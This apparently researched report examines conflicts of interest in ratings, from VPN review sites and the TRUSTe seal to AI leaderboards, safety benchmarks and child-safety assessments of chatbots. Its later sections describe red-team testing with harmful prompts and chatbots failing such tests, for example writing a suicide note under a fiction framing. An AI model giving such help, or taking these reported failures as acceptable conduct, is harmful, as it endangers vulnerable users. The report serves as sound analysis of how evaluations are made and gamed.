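None of this prevents honest mistakes. A lab that refuses all contact with vendors to stay independent may misconfigure their products, as NSS did. AMTSO allows contact but requires a record of it. AMTSO (2025) confirmed that a May 2025 test by the lab AVLab met its standard. Among other things, it checked that vendors could ask to review their products' configurations when the test ended, and that AVLab's report gave product versions and dates and referred to a test plan. A vendor could use such a review to persuade the lab to change a fair result,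 so it is safest if the lab also publishes any score it changes afterwards.

### VPN reviews and referral income

A virtual private network (VPN) carries a user's internet traffic through an encrypted connection to the VPN provider's server. This hides the traffic from the user's internet provider and whoever runs the local Wi-Fi, but the user has to trust the VPN provider instead. Many people choose a provider using review sites that depend on referral income.

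For *All of them claim to be the best* (2022), Ramesh, Vyas and Ensafi surveyed 1,252 American VPN users with help from the product-testing organisation Consumer Reports. To find a VPN, 61 per cent had searched the internet and 57 per cent (708 people) had used recommendation websites. Of those 708, 94 per cent considered the websites at least moderately trustworthy.

Ramesh and colleagues also interviewed people from nine VPN providers, and six of the nine said that review sites are driven mostly by money. They described sites that sold reviews and auctioned the top place in their rankings. One called the review business a "parasitic industry". Another said that running a VPN had become much cheaper over ten years, but subscriptions still cost the same because the review sites took the difference.

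The survey probably overstates how much people rely on reviews. Many of its respondents came through Consumer Reports, whose readers already like expert recommendations, and 59 per cent were over 65. In *Understanding How and Why University Students Use Virtual Private Networks* (2020), 19 of 32 students interviewed put a provider's good reputation first, while students who answered a survey cared most about cost, security and ease of use. The nine providers aren't neutral, because they compete for places in the same rankings, but they know first-hand what review sites ask for, and their complaints are specific.

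Readers have little chance of correcting for a bad review, because many don't know what a VPN does. About 40 per cent of people surveyed wrongly believed that their internet provider could still see which websites they visited through a VPN. People who considered themselves experts made this mistake about as often as others.

A VPN company can also buy a company that reviews VPNs. In March 2021 Kape Technologies, which already owned the VPNs CyberGhost, Private Internet Access and Zenmate, agreed to buy Webselenese for $149.1 million in cash and shares (Globes, *Kape acquires Israeli co Webselenese for $149m*). Webselenese ran review sites, including vpnMentor, and had over 8.5 million readers a month (Orbach, 2021, *Online platform Webselenese acquired by Teddy Sagi's Kape in $149 million deal*). Six months later, Kape agreed to buy another leading VPN, ExpressVPN, for $936 million.

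Kape described the sites to investors as "independent and highly valued", in a statement quoted in IFA Magazine's *Kape shares surge on acquisition of Webselenese*, and expected the purchase to raise its adjusted earnings per share by 65 per cent. Its chief executive called the deal a "force multiplier" for product development and customer reach, according to MergerLinks' *Kape Technologies to acquire Webselenese for $149m* (2021). Kape also promised that the sites would keep complete editorial independence, as TechRadar reported. These aims conflict because the purchase does less for Kape's customer reach each time a site advises a reader to buy a rival's VPN.

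When a review site's owner also owns a VPN, the effect on the site's recommendations is like that of a very high commission. Suppose the owner makes $60 when a reader buys its own VPN and $30 in commission when the reader buys a rival's, and that the site values a suitable recommendation at $100 more than an unsuitable one. In Inderst and Ottaviani's model, the site then recommends its owner's VPN whenever that VPN has at least a 35 per cent chance of being the more suitable one. A rival could offset this by paying a higher commission, but it would have to match everything the owner earns from selling its own VPN.

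*Kape Technologies (Formerly Crossrider) Now Owns ExpressVPN, CyberGhost, Private Internet Access, Zenmate* (Lekander, 2021) reported in September 2021 that Kape's review sites ranked Kape's own VPNs at the top. The theory predicts this, but a ranking on one date doesn't show that Kape's purchase of the sites caused it, since they might have ranked those VPNs at the top anyway. Lekander's own site also reviews VPNs and offers coupons for them, so it competes with Kape's sites for readers. A better test would compare the sites' archived rankings from before and after the March 2021 purchase with those of review sites that didn't change hands. Since 2024 a US rule has banned sellers from presenting review sites they control as independent.

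The soundest work on VPNs has come from people who measured a specific claim and earned nothing from VPN sales. Weinberg and others, cited by Ramesh and colleagues, studied 2,269 VPN servers and found that at least a third were definitely not in the advertised country and another third probably weren't. A reviewer who only tried the product would be unlikely to notice. But such a study doesn't tell readers which VPN to buy, which may be why they turn to ranking sites.

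### The TRUSTe privacy seal

TRUSTe sold websites a seal to show that they respected visitors' privacy. Companies such as Microsoft and eBay displayed it. TRUSTe began as a non-profit in the 1990s, when the internet industry hoped that private certification would make new laws unnecessary. In 1999 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, endorsed this approach.

In *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, Edelman (2009) tested whether sites with the seal were any safer. The data came from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software visited websites automatically. The software entered a different email address in each form it found and counted the messages that followed. It also installed each site's downloads on a separate virtual computer, scanned them for spyware, and looked for scams, excessive pop-up advertisements and links to other bad sites. Edelman examined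 about half a million of the most popular sites and treated those that failed SiteAdvisor's tests as untrustworthy.

| Sites | Number examined | Untrustworthy | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| With TRUSTe's seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without TRUSTe's seal | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| With BBBOnLine's privacy seal | 287 | 3 | 1.0% |

A seal is useful to a visitor only if good sites are more likely to hold it than bad ones. But about 3.8 in every 1,000 untrustworthy sites held TRUSTe's seal, compared with 1.7 in every 1,000 trustworthy ones. The difference remained when Edelman allowed for a site's popularity and type, and among sites that offered downloads or email forms, which have more ways to fail SiteAdvisor's tests.

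Edelman's explanation is adverse selection, in which dishonest sites are more eager to buy a seal that is easy to get because they have more to gain from looking honest. TRUSTe charged sites up to $7,999 a year and earned nothing from those it refused. It relied mainly on applicants' descriptions of themselves and on complaints from the public. Between January 2003 and Edelman's study, it received 3,416 complaints and concluded that none required a site to change anything, and it had revoked only two seals in ten years.

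The quality of TRUSTe's members also seems to have declined. None of the 28 sites it certified in January 1998 was untrustworthy by SiteAdvisor's later measure, compared with 3.4 per cent of 1,554 sites in January 2006. This resembles the cycle of earning and then exploiting trust in Mathis and colleagues' model. This evidence is weaker than the main comparison because Edelman had to assume each site had always behaved as it did when SiteAdvisor tested it.

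The strongest objection to the study is that SiteAdvisor and TRUSTe judged different things. TRUSTe's rules concerned personal information and didn't prohibit spyware or large volumes of email. A site called Maxmoolah held the seal although its privacy policy allowed it to share visitors' email addresses, and an address submitted there received 485 messages a week. Such a seal could comply with TRUSTe's rules and still mislead visitors, who tend to read it as a sign of general good conduct. Edelman also sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, a conflict of interest that the paper discloses.

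TRUSTe (2006) rejected an early version of the findings. It said that its process was rigorous, that on average 12 per cent of applicants failed to earn the seal, and that every certified site had to change something first. Those changes could be as small as new wording in a policy. TRUSTe's points are about its effort, and they don't contradict the finding that its members were worse than other sites. TRUSTe also pointed out that two of the worst examples, including Maxmoolah, no longer held the seal, which Edelman (2006) accepted.

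The Better Business Bureau, a network of local organisations that handle complaints about companies, ran the rival seal, BBBOnLine. It also charged the sites it certified, up to $7,000 a year, so payment by the rated firm can't by itself explain TRUSTe's results. BBBOnLine required each site to belong to a local bureau and have a satisfactory record of handling complaints, and its staff examined applicants in detail. Its members did better than the average site, but there were only 287 of them, so the difference could be due to chance. The checks were slow and few sites applied. BBBOnLine had issued only 631 privacy seals when it closed the programme to new applicants.

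The FTC acted against TRUSTe in November 2014, eight years after Edelman's first draft. TRUSTe had told the public that it rechecked every certified company each year. The FTC alleged that TRUSTe had failed to do this more than 1,000 times between 2006 and January 2013. It also alleged that TRUSTe had let clients keep describing it as a non-profit after it became a for-profit company in 2008.

TRUSTe settled without admitting wrongdoing and paid $200,000, or less than $200 for each missed check. Its chief executive called the problems isolated and said the company had carried out most of its reviews. The FTC (2015) approved the final order the following March, barring TRUSTe from misrepresenting its certification process or its corporate status. The case concerned what TRUSTe had told the public about its checks, so it did not establish whether the sites TRUSTe failed to check were any worse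 than the rest.

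## Studies of AI leaderboards and consumer ratings

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed study of an AI ranking. It examines Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks models by how much users like their answers, and argues that the site's operators let a few large developers test many versions of a model in private and publish only the best score.

Chatbot Arena doesn't measure safety. Someone who asks for dangerous instructions may well vote for the model that supplies them. But developers also want good safety scores, and they could select those scores in the same way. The study is useful because there is far more data on Chatbot Arena than on any safety rating.

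### How Chatbot Arena ranks models

A user types a prompt, sees answers from two anonymous models and votes for one or declares a tie. The operators call each comparison a battle. They turn the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method that is also common in sport and online gaming. On Arena's scale, a model with score A beats a model with score B with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((B − A)/400)).

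A model with a 100-point lead over another wins about 64 per cent of the battles between them, and one with a 10-point lead wins about 51 per cent. The method accounts for the strength of each model's opponents, so it can rank two models that have never met. However, it assumes that each score is an unbiased estimate, which is no longer true if a developer publishes only the best of several scores.

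Singh and colleagues assembled data on about 2 million battles, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. To find private tests, they also collected 5,800 battles from Arena in early 2025 and recorded the anonymous models' answers about their identity. They attributed 27 private versions to Meta, which was about to release its Llama 4 models, and 10 to Google. Reka, a small start-up, had one and academic labs had none. Meta had 43 if Arena's separate leaderboard for models that handle images is included.

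Models don't always identify themselves correctly, and the abstract of the conference version of *The Leaderboard Illusion* attributes the 27 versions only to "one provider". But Arena, which operates the leaderboard, doesn't dispute that number in its reply, *Our Response*, though it disputes many of the study's other claims.

### What private testing was worth

Singh and colleagues, many of whom work at Cohere, secretly entered two identical copies of the company's Aya-Vision-8B model to measure the effect of luck. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four models in between. Two different versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

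Arena replied that the identical copies' margins of error overlap, so the gap is ordinary noise. That is correct, but a developer can exploit the noise by publishing the higher score, which moves it up four places without any improvement to the model. The margins were about 20 points either way, which implies a standard deviation of about 11 if they are 95 per cent intervals. By the earlier calculation for rating shopping, the highest-scoring of 27 equally good versions would then score about 22 points too high on average.

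The size of the gain in practice is harder to estimate. Singh and colleagues write that testing 10 versions adds about 100 points, but elsewhere that testing 20 adds about 50. Both figures come from simulations, and Arena rightly objects that such results depend on how much variation the researchers assume. Arena's own estimate is a gain of about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes. That would raise a model's win rate against an equal opponent from 50 to 51.6 per cent, which is a small advantage, but four models scored within 17 points of one another.

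Arena's best argument is that the bias from a lucky start fades. Early luck doesn't affect the votes cast after a model's release, so those votes pull its score back towards the true level. Any lasting gain has to come from a better model, and Arena considers it good to help developers find their best one. This answers the worry about luck over the long run, but a developer gets the most publicity from its ranking at launch, before many new votes have come in.

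The argument also assumes that the developer releases the version that won, but Singh and colleagues point out that nothing guaranteed this. In April 2025, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick reached second place with a version tuned for conversation, which differed from the one Meta released to the public. Ten years earlier, Qihoo 360 had similarly given antivirus labs a version that differed from its public release.

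### Unequal access to users' prompts

Developers also get data from Arena, because each battle shows them a real user's prompt. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4 per cent of this data and Google 19.2 per cent, while 83 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, together received 29.7 per cent. A single Google or OpenAI model appeared in up to 34 per cent of battles on its busiest day, compared with 3.3 per cent for a Reka model. Arena's operators had also almost stopped showing 205 of the 243 models, but officially listed only 47 as retired.

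Arena said it shows the best models more often to give users a better experience. It also said the study wrongly put open models' share at 8.8 per cent instead of 40.9 per cent. Most of that disagreement is about definitions. The study's figure of 8.9 per cent covers only fully open-source models, and adding its figure for open-weight models gives 38.6 per cent.

Singh and colleagues then tested whether the Arena data helps by training versions of a model on different mixtures of examples. When the share of Arena data rose from zero to 70 per cent, the model's win rate on a test called ArenaHard rose from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent. Arena denies that the result applies to its live ranking, because ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 questions with an AI judge.

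Singh and colleagues defend using ArenaHard as a stand-in for Chatbot Arena by citing a 98.6 per cent correlation between the two. This supports their case less than it seems to, because the correlation describes models in general and might not hold for a model trained for one of the two tests. But their training brought little benefit on other tasks, which suggests that the model had learned what this kind of test rewards.

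Singh and colleagues disclose that Cohere competes on the leaderboard and that the study began after Cohere staff noticed Arena was showing one of the company's models unusually rarely. Arena adds that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025, two to three times as many as for xAI or OpenAI. This conflict of interest is a good reason to distrust the more dramatic simulation, because the researchers chose its assumptions. It matters much less for the counts of battles or the scores of the identical copies.

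The two sides also disagree about whether private testing was a privilege. Arena published a policy on unreleased models in March 2024 and says any developer could submit as many versions as its capacity allowed. Singh and colleagues infer from the lopsided numbers that only some developers knew. Even if everyone knew, the rule would favour a company that can submit 27 versions over a university that can submit one.

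### Arena's new rules and new business

In its reply, Arena promised to state explicitly that every developer may test several versions, and to mark the models it retires. It would also label a score "provisional" until it had 2,000 new votes, but only if more than 10 versions had been tested privately at the same time. A developer could avoid the label by stopping at 10 and, if the versions are equally good, still get about three quarters of the benefit of testing 27. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every score permanently and to allow perhaps three private versions at a time.

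According to Contrary Research, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, launched Arena, then turned it into a company in 2025 and raised $100 million that May. That September, the company began selling evaluations to developers and other businesses, and in January 2026 investors valued it at $1.7 billion.

Arena now sells ancillary services to companies it ranks, as the Indian credit rating agencies did. *The Leaderboard Illusion* covers the period before these sales, so it can't show whether they affect the ranking. Because the scores come from users' votes, Arena's operators have little room to raise a client's score directly. But the operators decide which models to show, how often to show them and when to retire them, and a wish to please clients would be much harder to spot there.

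### FrontierMath and a late disclosure

FrontierMath is a set of very hard, mostly secret mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. On 20 December 2024 OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved 25.2 per cent of them, up from a previous best of 2.0 per cent, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. The public learned the same day that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark.

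The LessWrong post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* pointed out in January 2025 that the first four versions of Epoch AI's paper hadn't acknowledged OpenAI's support, and that many of the people working on the problems hadn't known about it. More than 60 mathematicians had contributed, and The Decoder reported that most had expected only Epoch AI to use their work.

OpenAI's access to much of the benchmark was more troubling than its funding, because outsiders had to trust that it hadn't used the problems to improve o3. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on them, and conceded that Epoch AI had made mistakes. There is no public evidence that OpenAI broke the agreement, but a test is kept secret so that readers don't have to rely on such promises.

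Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that Epoch AI got OpenAI's permission before announcing their partnership, and that the announcement omitted who owned the problems and who could see them. OpenAI, whose models were being rated, therefore had a say in when readers learned of the conflict of interest. Epoch AI promised to tell future contributors about funding and data access before they took part, and to disclose both publicly. OpenAI had meanwhile commissioned Epoch AI to write harder problems.

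Epoch AI published an unwelcome result despite its funding from OpenAI. In April 2025 it tested the released version of o3 and got a score of about 10 per cent. The result wasn't exactly comparable with OpenAI's December test, which had used a different version of the model, more computing power and a different set of problems. Still, a rater that wanted to please its client could have skipped the test. Epoch AI also has other sources of money. Its *Our Funding* lists $70,000 from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving for improvements to FrontierMath in March 2025, and $22.7 million in general support in October 2026.

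### AILuminate

Selecting the luckiest score would work less well on AILuminate, the MLCommons safety benchmark, because the test is large. Its first version used 12,000 hidden prompts. If a model gives a forbidden answer to 1 per cent of such prompts, the measured rate varies by chance with a standard deviation of only about 0.09 percentage points. The best of 27 attempts would have a measured rate of about 0.82 per cent, which would change the grade only if the model was already close to a cutoff.

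Training towards the test is a bigger concern. MLCommons also wrote 12,000 practice prompts so that developers could find weaknesses before the official test. A developer can tune a model to the kinds of questions MLCommons asks without seeing the official prompts. Some of that tuning will make the model safer for everyone, but some may help little outside the test, just as training on Arena data did little for Singh and colleagues' model on other tasks.

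MLCommons' members include Google, Meta and Microsoft, and technical experts from all three helped develop AILuminate. Involving developers is useful because they know a lot about how models fail, but it also gives rated firms a say in which answers count as violations, much as antivirus vendors had a say in AMTSO's testing standard. A rule that was too lenient on every developer would raise all the grades, so comparing them wouldn't reveal the problem.

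A developer's ability to keep a poor grade private matters more than the number of times it may be tested. Nobody appears to have audited a safety leaderboard for hidden grades the way Singh and colleagues audited Arena. An auditor would need the operator's record of every test, including the private ones.

### Rankings from companies that sell protection

Some safety rankings come from companies that sell guardrails (software that screens a model's inputs and outputs) or red-teaming (expert attacks on a model to find its weaknesses). These companies gain when models look unsafe, because worried buyers purchase protection. This biases them toward low safety ratings, whereas raters in most of the older markets are biased toward high ones.

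In January 2025 Cisco tested DeepSeek's R1 model with 50 harmful prompts. R1 blocked none of them, while OpenAI's o1-preview blocked most. Cisco had announced a product for securing AI systems earlier that month. CalypsoAI, another seller of guardrails, launched a leaderboard ranking models by their resistance to attack in February 2025, and the network security company F5 bought CalypsoAI later that year. Companies like these pay for their own tests and decide which results to publish, so a developer can't easily suppress a bad score.

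Cisco's result is fairly convincing despite its conflict of interest. Cisco took the prompts from HarmBench, a public collection, so others could repeat the test. R1 also failed to block any of the 50 prompts, which implies with 95 per cent confidence that it would block no more than about 6 per cent of such prompts. A ranking that uses a company's own secret attacks deserves less trust, because readers cannot tell whether the company chose the attacks that its product stops.

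A seller can make a model look much worse without falsifying anything. If an attack works 5 per cent of the time and the seller counts a model as broken when any of 20 attempts succeeds, the model will count as broken 64 per cent of the time. This method is reasonable for measuring the risk from a determined attacker who can keep trying, but misleading for an office worker who asks once. The order of the models may stay the same even when the percentages are inflated, so buyers can put more weight on the order than on the percentages.

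Companies that rank models and sell safety products may also want developers as clients. A company that sells red-teaming to one developer and guardrails to that developer's customers has a reason to rate that developer leniently and emphasize the risks of other developers' models. If the company listed its clients beside its ranking, readers could look for this pattern.

### Common Sense Media and the companies it rates

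Common Sense Media has rated AI products since 2023 and has worked with OpenAI for almost as long. OpenAI was among the first companies to take part in the ratings system (Common Sense Media, 2023). Four months later, Common Sense Media (2024) announced a partnership in which the two would write guidance for families and use Common Sense Media's ratings and standards to pick out family-friendly chatbots in OpenAI's online store. Common Sense Media's *Progress happens when everyone's at the table* still lists OpenAI as a partner, along with Google, Apple and Snap.

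In May 2026 Common Sense Media opened its Youth AI Safety Institute with a budget of $20 million a year. That is a large sum for an organisation that Chronicle of Philanthropy's *How Common Sense Media Is Fighting for Kids* described as having $34 million. The institute names its funders, which include Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation, but not how much each one gives, so readers can't tell how much losing either of them would hurt it.

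If funding had made the raters more lenient, the funders' grades should have held up better than other companies'. The older grades in the table come from Common Sense Media's *New Analysis of Generative AI Chatbots Shows Signs of Improvement and Risks* (2024) and from Tech Policy Press, and most of the newer ones come from the Youth AI Safety Institute.

| Company | Tie to Common Sense Media | Earlier rating | Later rating |
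|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Funds the institute | Claude: minimal risk (August 2024) | Claude: moderate risk (March 2026) |
| OpenAI | Partner; its foundation funds the institute | ChatGPT-5: high risk (by May 2026) | ChatGPT for Teens: unacceptable risk (October 2026) |
| Google | Partner | Gemini: low risk (August 2024) | AI features in Google Search: unacceptable risk (July 2026) |
| xAI | None listed | None listed | Grok: unacceptable risk (January 2026) |

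The ratings became harsher for funders too, and OpenAI received the worst possible grade five months after the institute named OpenAI's foundation as a funder. This is evidence against the simple suspicion that a donation protects a company from a bad grade. It doesn't settle whether Claude's milder grade was fair. Common Sense Media published that grade six weeks before it announced Anthropic's support, and the public record doesn't show when they began discussing funding.

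Youth AI Safety Institute's *Claude* advises teenagers not to use Claude for emotional support and criticises Anthropic for weakening a safety commitment. After showing signs of suicidal thoughts in one chat, testers could open another and get detailed information about harmful substances. Claude also wrote a realistic suicide note when a tester described it as fiction. However, Claude handled crises well within a single conversation and kept directing testers to people who could help.

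The Youth AI Safety Institute's *How we conduct AI risk assessments* sets out a grid that rates risk by a harm's severity and likelihood. A severe harm counts as high risk even if it is unlikely, and as unacceptable if it is any more likely. Claude's "moderate" overall rating therefore suggests that the raters either didn't consider these failures severe or were using an earlier method, and both are plausible. The institute says its full report on Claude contains every prompt, result and detailed score, so outsiders could check the rating against the evidence, much as Griffin and Tang checked CDO ratings against the agency's model.

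The institute treats a failure as more serious when a product has millions of young users, which complicates comparisons between products. Two fifths of 9- to 17-year-olds mentioned ChatGPT in the institute's survey, while few teenagers report using Claude, which Anthropic restricts to adults. Weighting failures by popularity is a sensible way to measure harm to children as a whole. But a parent choosing between two chatbots wants to know which is safer for one child, and the gap between a "moderate" and an "unacceptable" rating partly reflects how many other children use each product.

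The institute's safeguards address the most direct kinds of pressure. The institute asks a company for information before testing but finishes the work even if the company doesn't answer. It shows the company its findings before publication and considers factual corrections, but the company can't approve or edit the report. Common Sense Media also bars current employees and affiliates of funders and partners from the institute's advisory board. Former employees may serve, and one adviser used to run search and AI at Google.

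Tech Policy Press asked Bruce Reed, the organisation's head of AI, about the conflict. He said that companies have no say in the tests or in what the institute publishes. He pointed to 20 years of ratings and added, "We get yelled at all the time by the companies whose products we rate." That long record gives the organisation a reputation with parents that it could lose. However, it earned most of that record by reviewing films, games and apps, before it took money from AI developers to rate AI.

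The institute depends little on developers for access, which may protect it better than its rules do. It tests products through ordinary accounts registered to teenagers, so a developer that dislikes a rating can't easily prevent the next one. But the institute acknowledges that its final ratings rest on the judgement of its researchers and advisers, which leaves room for the sincere bias that Moore and colleagues found in professional auditors.

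### The dispute over ChatGPT for Teens

OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, a set of protections for users aged 13 to 17, on 18 August 2026. The Youth AI Safety Institute had tested ChatGPT that summer, so it ran the same prompts again after the launch on the same kinds of accounts. Its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* reports the results of more than 4,000 prompts. Child psychiatrists and a paediatrician reviewed the answers, according to KQED's *Keep Teens Off ChatGPT, Says Youth AI Safety Institute*.

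Some protections worked, including the refusal of explicit sexual role-play. But after the launch, ChatGPT missed more than a quarter of the cases in which the reviewers thought it should have directed a teenager to crisis support. It also fell below the institute's 95 per cent threshold on three of five severe harms. Testers discussed suicide, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent, and no parent received an alert. The institute asked OpenAI to stop marketing the product and to keep teenagers off ChatGPT.

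*Not safe for kids* (Fried, 2026) reported that OpenAI disputed the testing, saying that much of the work on alerts took place before the parents' and teenagers' accounts had finished linking, which can take several hours. The institute had noticed that alerts arrived only on accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations, and concluded that the system responds more to a teenager's history than to the seriousness of one message.

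Both explanations fit the results, because the accounts with a long history also had plenty of time to link. Testing accounts that had been linked for several days but had no long history would distinguish between the two explanations. If OpenAI is right, the institute made the same kind of mistake as NSS Labs made with Falcon, though a parent might still want to know that the alerts don't work for the first few hours.

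OpenAI also said that its own, larger data showed ChatGPT displaying crisis hotlines to under-18s more often during the period. This is compatible with the institute's finding, since ChatGPT can show hotlines more often and still miss a quarter of the cases that need one. Other disagreements were about how features should work. For example, teenagers can leave the study mode that parents schedule, which the institute counted as a failure and OpenAI described as intentional.

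Nothing in this record shows that a company's money changed any of Common Sense Media's grades. A second, blind grading of the institute's transcripts, like the one suggested for the evaluator trial, could help test whether this happened, though the reviewers might still recognise a chatbot by its style.

### Referral links in AI reviews

Many technology sites that review or report on AI products earn referral income. Future, which publishes Tom's Guide and TechRadar, says so in a notice on its articles. Publishers can also have larger interests in AI companies. In December 2024, Future agreed to a partnership with OpenAI to bring its journalism into ChatGPT. Ziff Davis, which owned PCMag and CNET at the time, sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in April 2025.

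A general notice about commissions doesn't help readers much in judging a particular review. In Inderst and Ottaviani's model, the bias depends on the difference between the commissions on rival products, so readers would need to know which of the chatbots being compared earn the site a commission. A site that earns commissions only on laptops and headphones has no such reason to prefer one chatbot to another.

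There is no direct evidence that commissions affect what these sites write about AI safety. As with Kape's VPN review sites, archived pages could show whether a site gives a product's safety problems less space after it starts earning money from that product, but only the sites and the sellers know the commission rates.

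## Safety indexes that grade developers from outside

A safety index grades the company behind a model on things like how it tests its products, what it has promised to do about dangerous ones, and whether its employees can safely report problems. The publisher can do this without charging developers or asking them for special access. Its staff read system cards, policies, research papers and news reports, look up results on public benchmarks, and send each company a questionnaire. If a developer dislikes its grade and leaves the next questionnaire blank, the publisher can still grade it. The value of keeping the developer's cooperation, V in the earlier model of an evaluator's choice, is therefore small.

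In exchange, the publisher gives up most of its ability to check what it reads. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) acknowledges it can't verify companies' claims and has to assume official reports are truthful. It also doesn't grade how much a company spends on protecting its models' weights from theft, because companies rarely disclose this spending.

### How the Future of Life Institute grades companies

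The Future of Life Institute is an American non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, especially AI. The fourth edition of its safety index, from Summer 2026, covers nine developers. The institute used Arena's leaderboard to help choose them and also sought to include at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia.

The index has 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment (6 indicators), current harms (9), safety frameworks (4), existential safety (4), governance and accountability (4), and information sharing (10). A safety framework is a company's published policy for identifying and limiting catastrophic risks. The existential safety domain covers a company's plans for controlling AI that could match or exceed human abilities.

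Staff emailed the companies a 35-question survey in April, with 16 questions on whistleblowing. They gathered evidence until 3 June 2026 and arranged it in grading sheets. Seven outside experts, all volunteers, then graded the companies in the domains they knew best, on a scale from A+ (4.3 points) to F (0). The reviewers decided for themselves how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades within each domain, then averaged the six domain scores.

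The letter grades can make small differences look large. Anthropic's overall score of 2.66 was 0.04 short of a B−. OpenAI's 2.28 was 0.02 short of the C+ it had received in December 2025. The institute's text still lists OpenAI's grade as a C+, but its table lists a C. If all seven reviewers grade a domain, one reviewer raising one grade from C to C+ adds about 0.007 to the company's overall score, so three such changes would have restored OpenAI's C+.

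### Results and changes since December 2025

| Developer | Score, July 2026 | Grade, July 2026 | Grade, December 2025 | Answered survey, July 2026 | Answered survey, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D | Yes | No |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D− | D | Yes | Yes |
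| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D− | D− | No | No |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D | No | Yes |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D | No | No |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | Not graded | No | Not graded |

No company scored above D+ in existential safety. The reviewers also judged that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause if their models approached danger thresholds. Anthropic, for example, had replaced a commitment to pause on its own with one to consider pausing, depending on what its competitors did.

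xAI fell furthest in the ranking, from fourth to seventh. Alibaba rose from eighth to sixth, though its grade stayed at D−, and Meta rose from sixth to fourth. Meta had published a fuller safety framework. Reviewers criticised xAI over reports that its chatbot Grok had produced sexual images of children, and found gaps in its testing for dangerous abilities. The institute had also added two indicators, on safety incidents and on military use, so some of the change since December may come from asking different questions.

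### Whether answering the survey raises a grade

The five companies that answered the 2026 survey scored 1.83 on average, and the four that didn't scored 0.58. Every company that answered scored higher than every company that didn't. If answering were unrelated to grades, the chance of this would be 1 in 126. Answering may raise a company's grade, companies with better safety practices may be more willing to answer, or both.

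Developers get some direct credit for answering the survey, because taking part is one of the ten indicators for information sharing. If the ten counted equally, full marks instead of zero on that indicator would add only 0.07 to the overall score, compared with a gap of 1.25 between the two groups.

Survey answers can also fill gaps in the evidence. In a December 2025 grading sheet on outside testing, the Future of Life Institute entered "Not Mentioned" for Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba, none of which had answered its survey. xAI had an entry because it told the institute that it commissioned outside tests, though it didn't name the testers. Reviewers could give xAI credit for a claim that nobody outside the company could check.

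The grades for current harms suggest that companies that answered the survey differ from those that didn't for reasons other than their answers. These grades rely mainly on benchmark results, public incidents and product safeguards, while the survey was mostly about other subjects. Yet the companies that answered also scored 1.22 points higher here on the published letter grades, almost the same as the overall gap. A company with a large safety staff is likely to have both safer products and someone available to fill in a questionnaire.

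Companies that answered one survey but not another seem to offer a better comparison. Kulp (2025), in *It's 'kind of jarring'*, reported that Meta was the only American company that hadn't answered the December survey. Meta answered the next one and its grade rose, while xAI stopped answering and its grade fell. But Meta's new framework would have raised its grade anyway, and the reports about Grok would have lowered xAI's. Z.ai and Alibaba, both Chinese companies without a published framework, scored 0.01 apart although only Z.ai answered. That counts against answering having a large effect, but it is only one pair.

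Answering honestly can also expose a company to criticism. OpenAI was the only company to disclose when its outside testing took place relative to its own staff's use of a model. It acknowledged that the testing finished only after a period of broad internal use, and the institute then advised it to assess the risks of internal use earlier. A company that didn't disclose the same practice would have avoided that criticism.

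Max Tegmark, the institute's chair, told Axios that the survey was already influencing discussions inside companies, and noted that more than half of the companies had taken part (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*). That is some evidence that developers care about their grades, but participation didn't grow between the last two editions. Five of eight companies answered in December, and five of nine in July.

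### Grading documents instead of conduct

Writing a good safety policy is easier than following it, and outsiders see the policy before they see whether the company complies. The Future of Life Institute's website lists ways for companies to improve future scores "with relatively modest effort". Its first suggestion for the four companies without a safety framework is to publish one.

Documents can still matter, because a detailed promise gives regulators and journalists something to compare with the company's behaviour. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) points out that a California law allows fines of up to $1 million each time a large developer violates its own framework, although it's unclear what counts as a violation. But the prospect of a fine gives a company a reason to make its promises vague.

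Some developers break safety promises soon after making them. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card (also called a system card), although its framework had committed it to sharing test results. An earlier draft of that framework had also set specific limits on dangerous abilities. xAI removed them from the final version, and Grok 4 exceeded the draft's limits in cybersecurity tests.

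The Future of Life Institute's grades show that a company's safety documents and its outcomes can differ widely. Meta got a C− for its safety framework but a D− for current harms. Alibaba and Z.ai, which have no framework, got a D− for frameworks but a C− for current harms. The current harms grade is an imperfect measure of conduct because it relies partly on benchmarks, which the institute concedes understate real harm. Still, ranking these three companies by their frameworks alone would put Meta first, even though it got the lowest grade of the three for current harms.

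The institute's main safeguard is to grade conduct alongside policy where it can. For instance, it has separate indicators for the quality of a company's whistleblowing policy and for how the company has treated whistleblowers. Reviewers thought Meta's policy reasonable but marked the company down for enforcing an agreement that stopped a former employee from criticising it. Anthropic's retreat from its promise to pause drew strong criticism, but reviewers still gave its framework the highest grade, a B−. It matters that they didn't rank it below the frameworks of companies that had promised less, because a company that had never promised to pause had no such promise to break.

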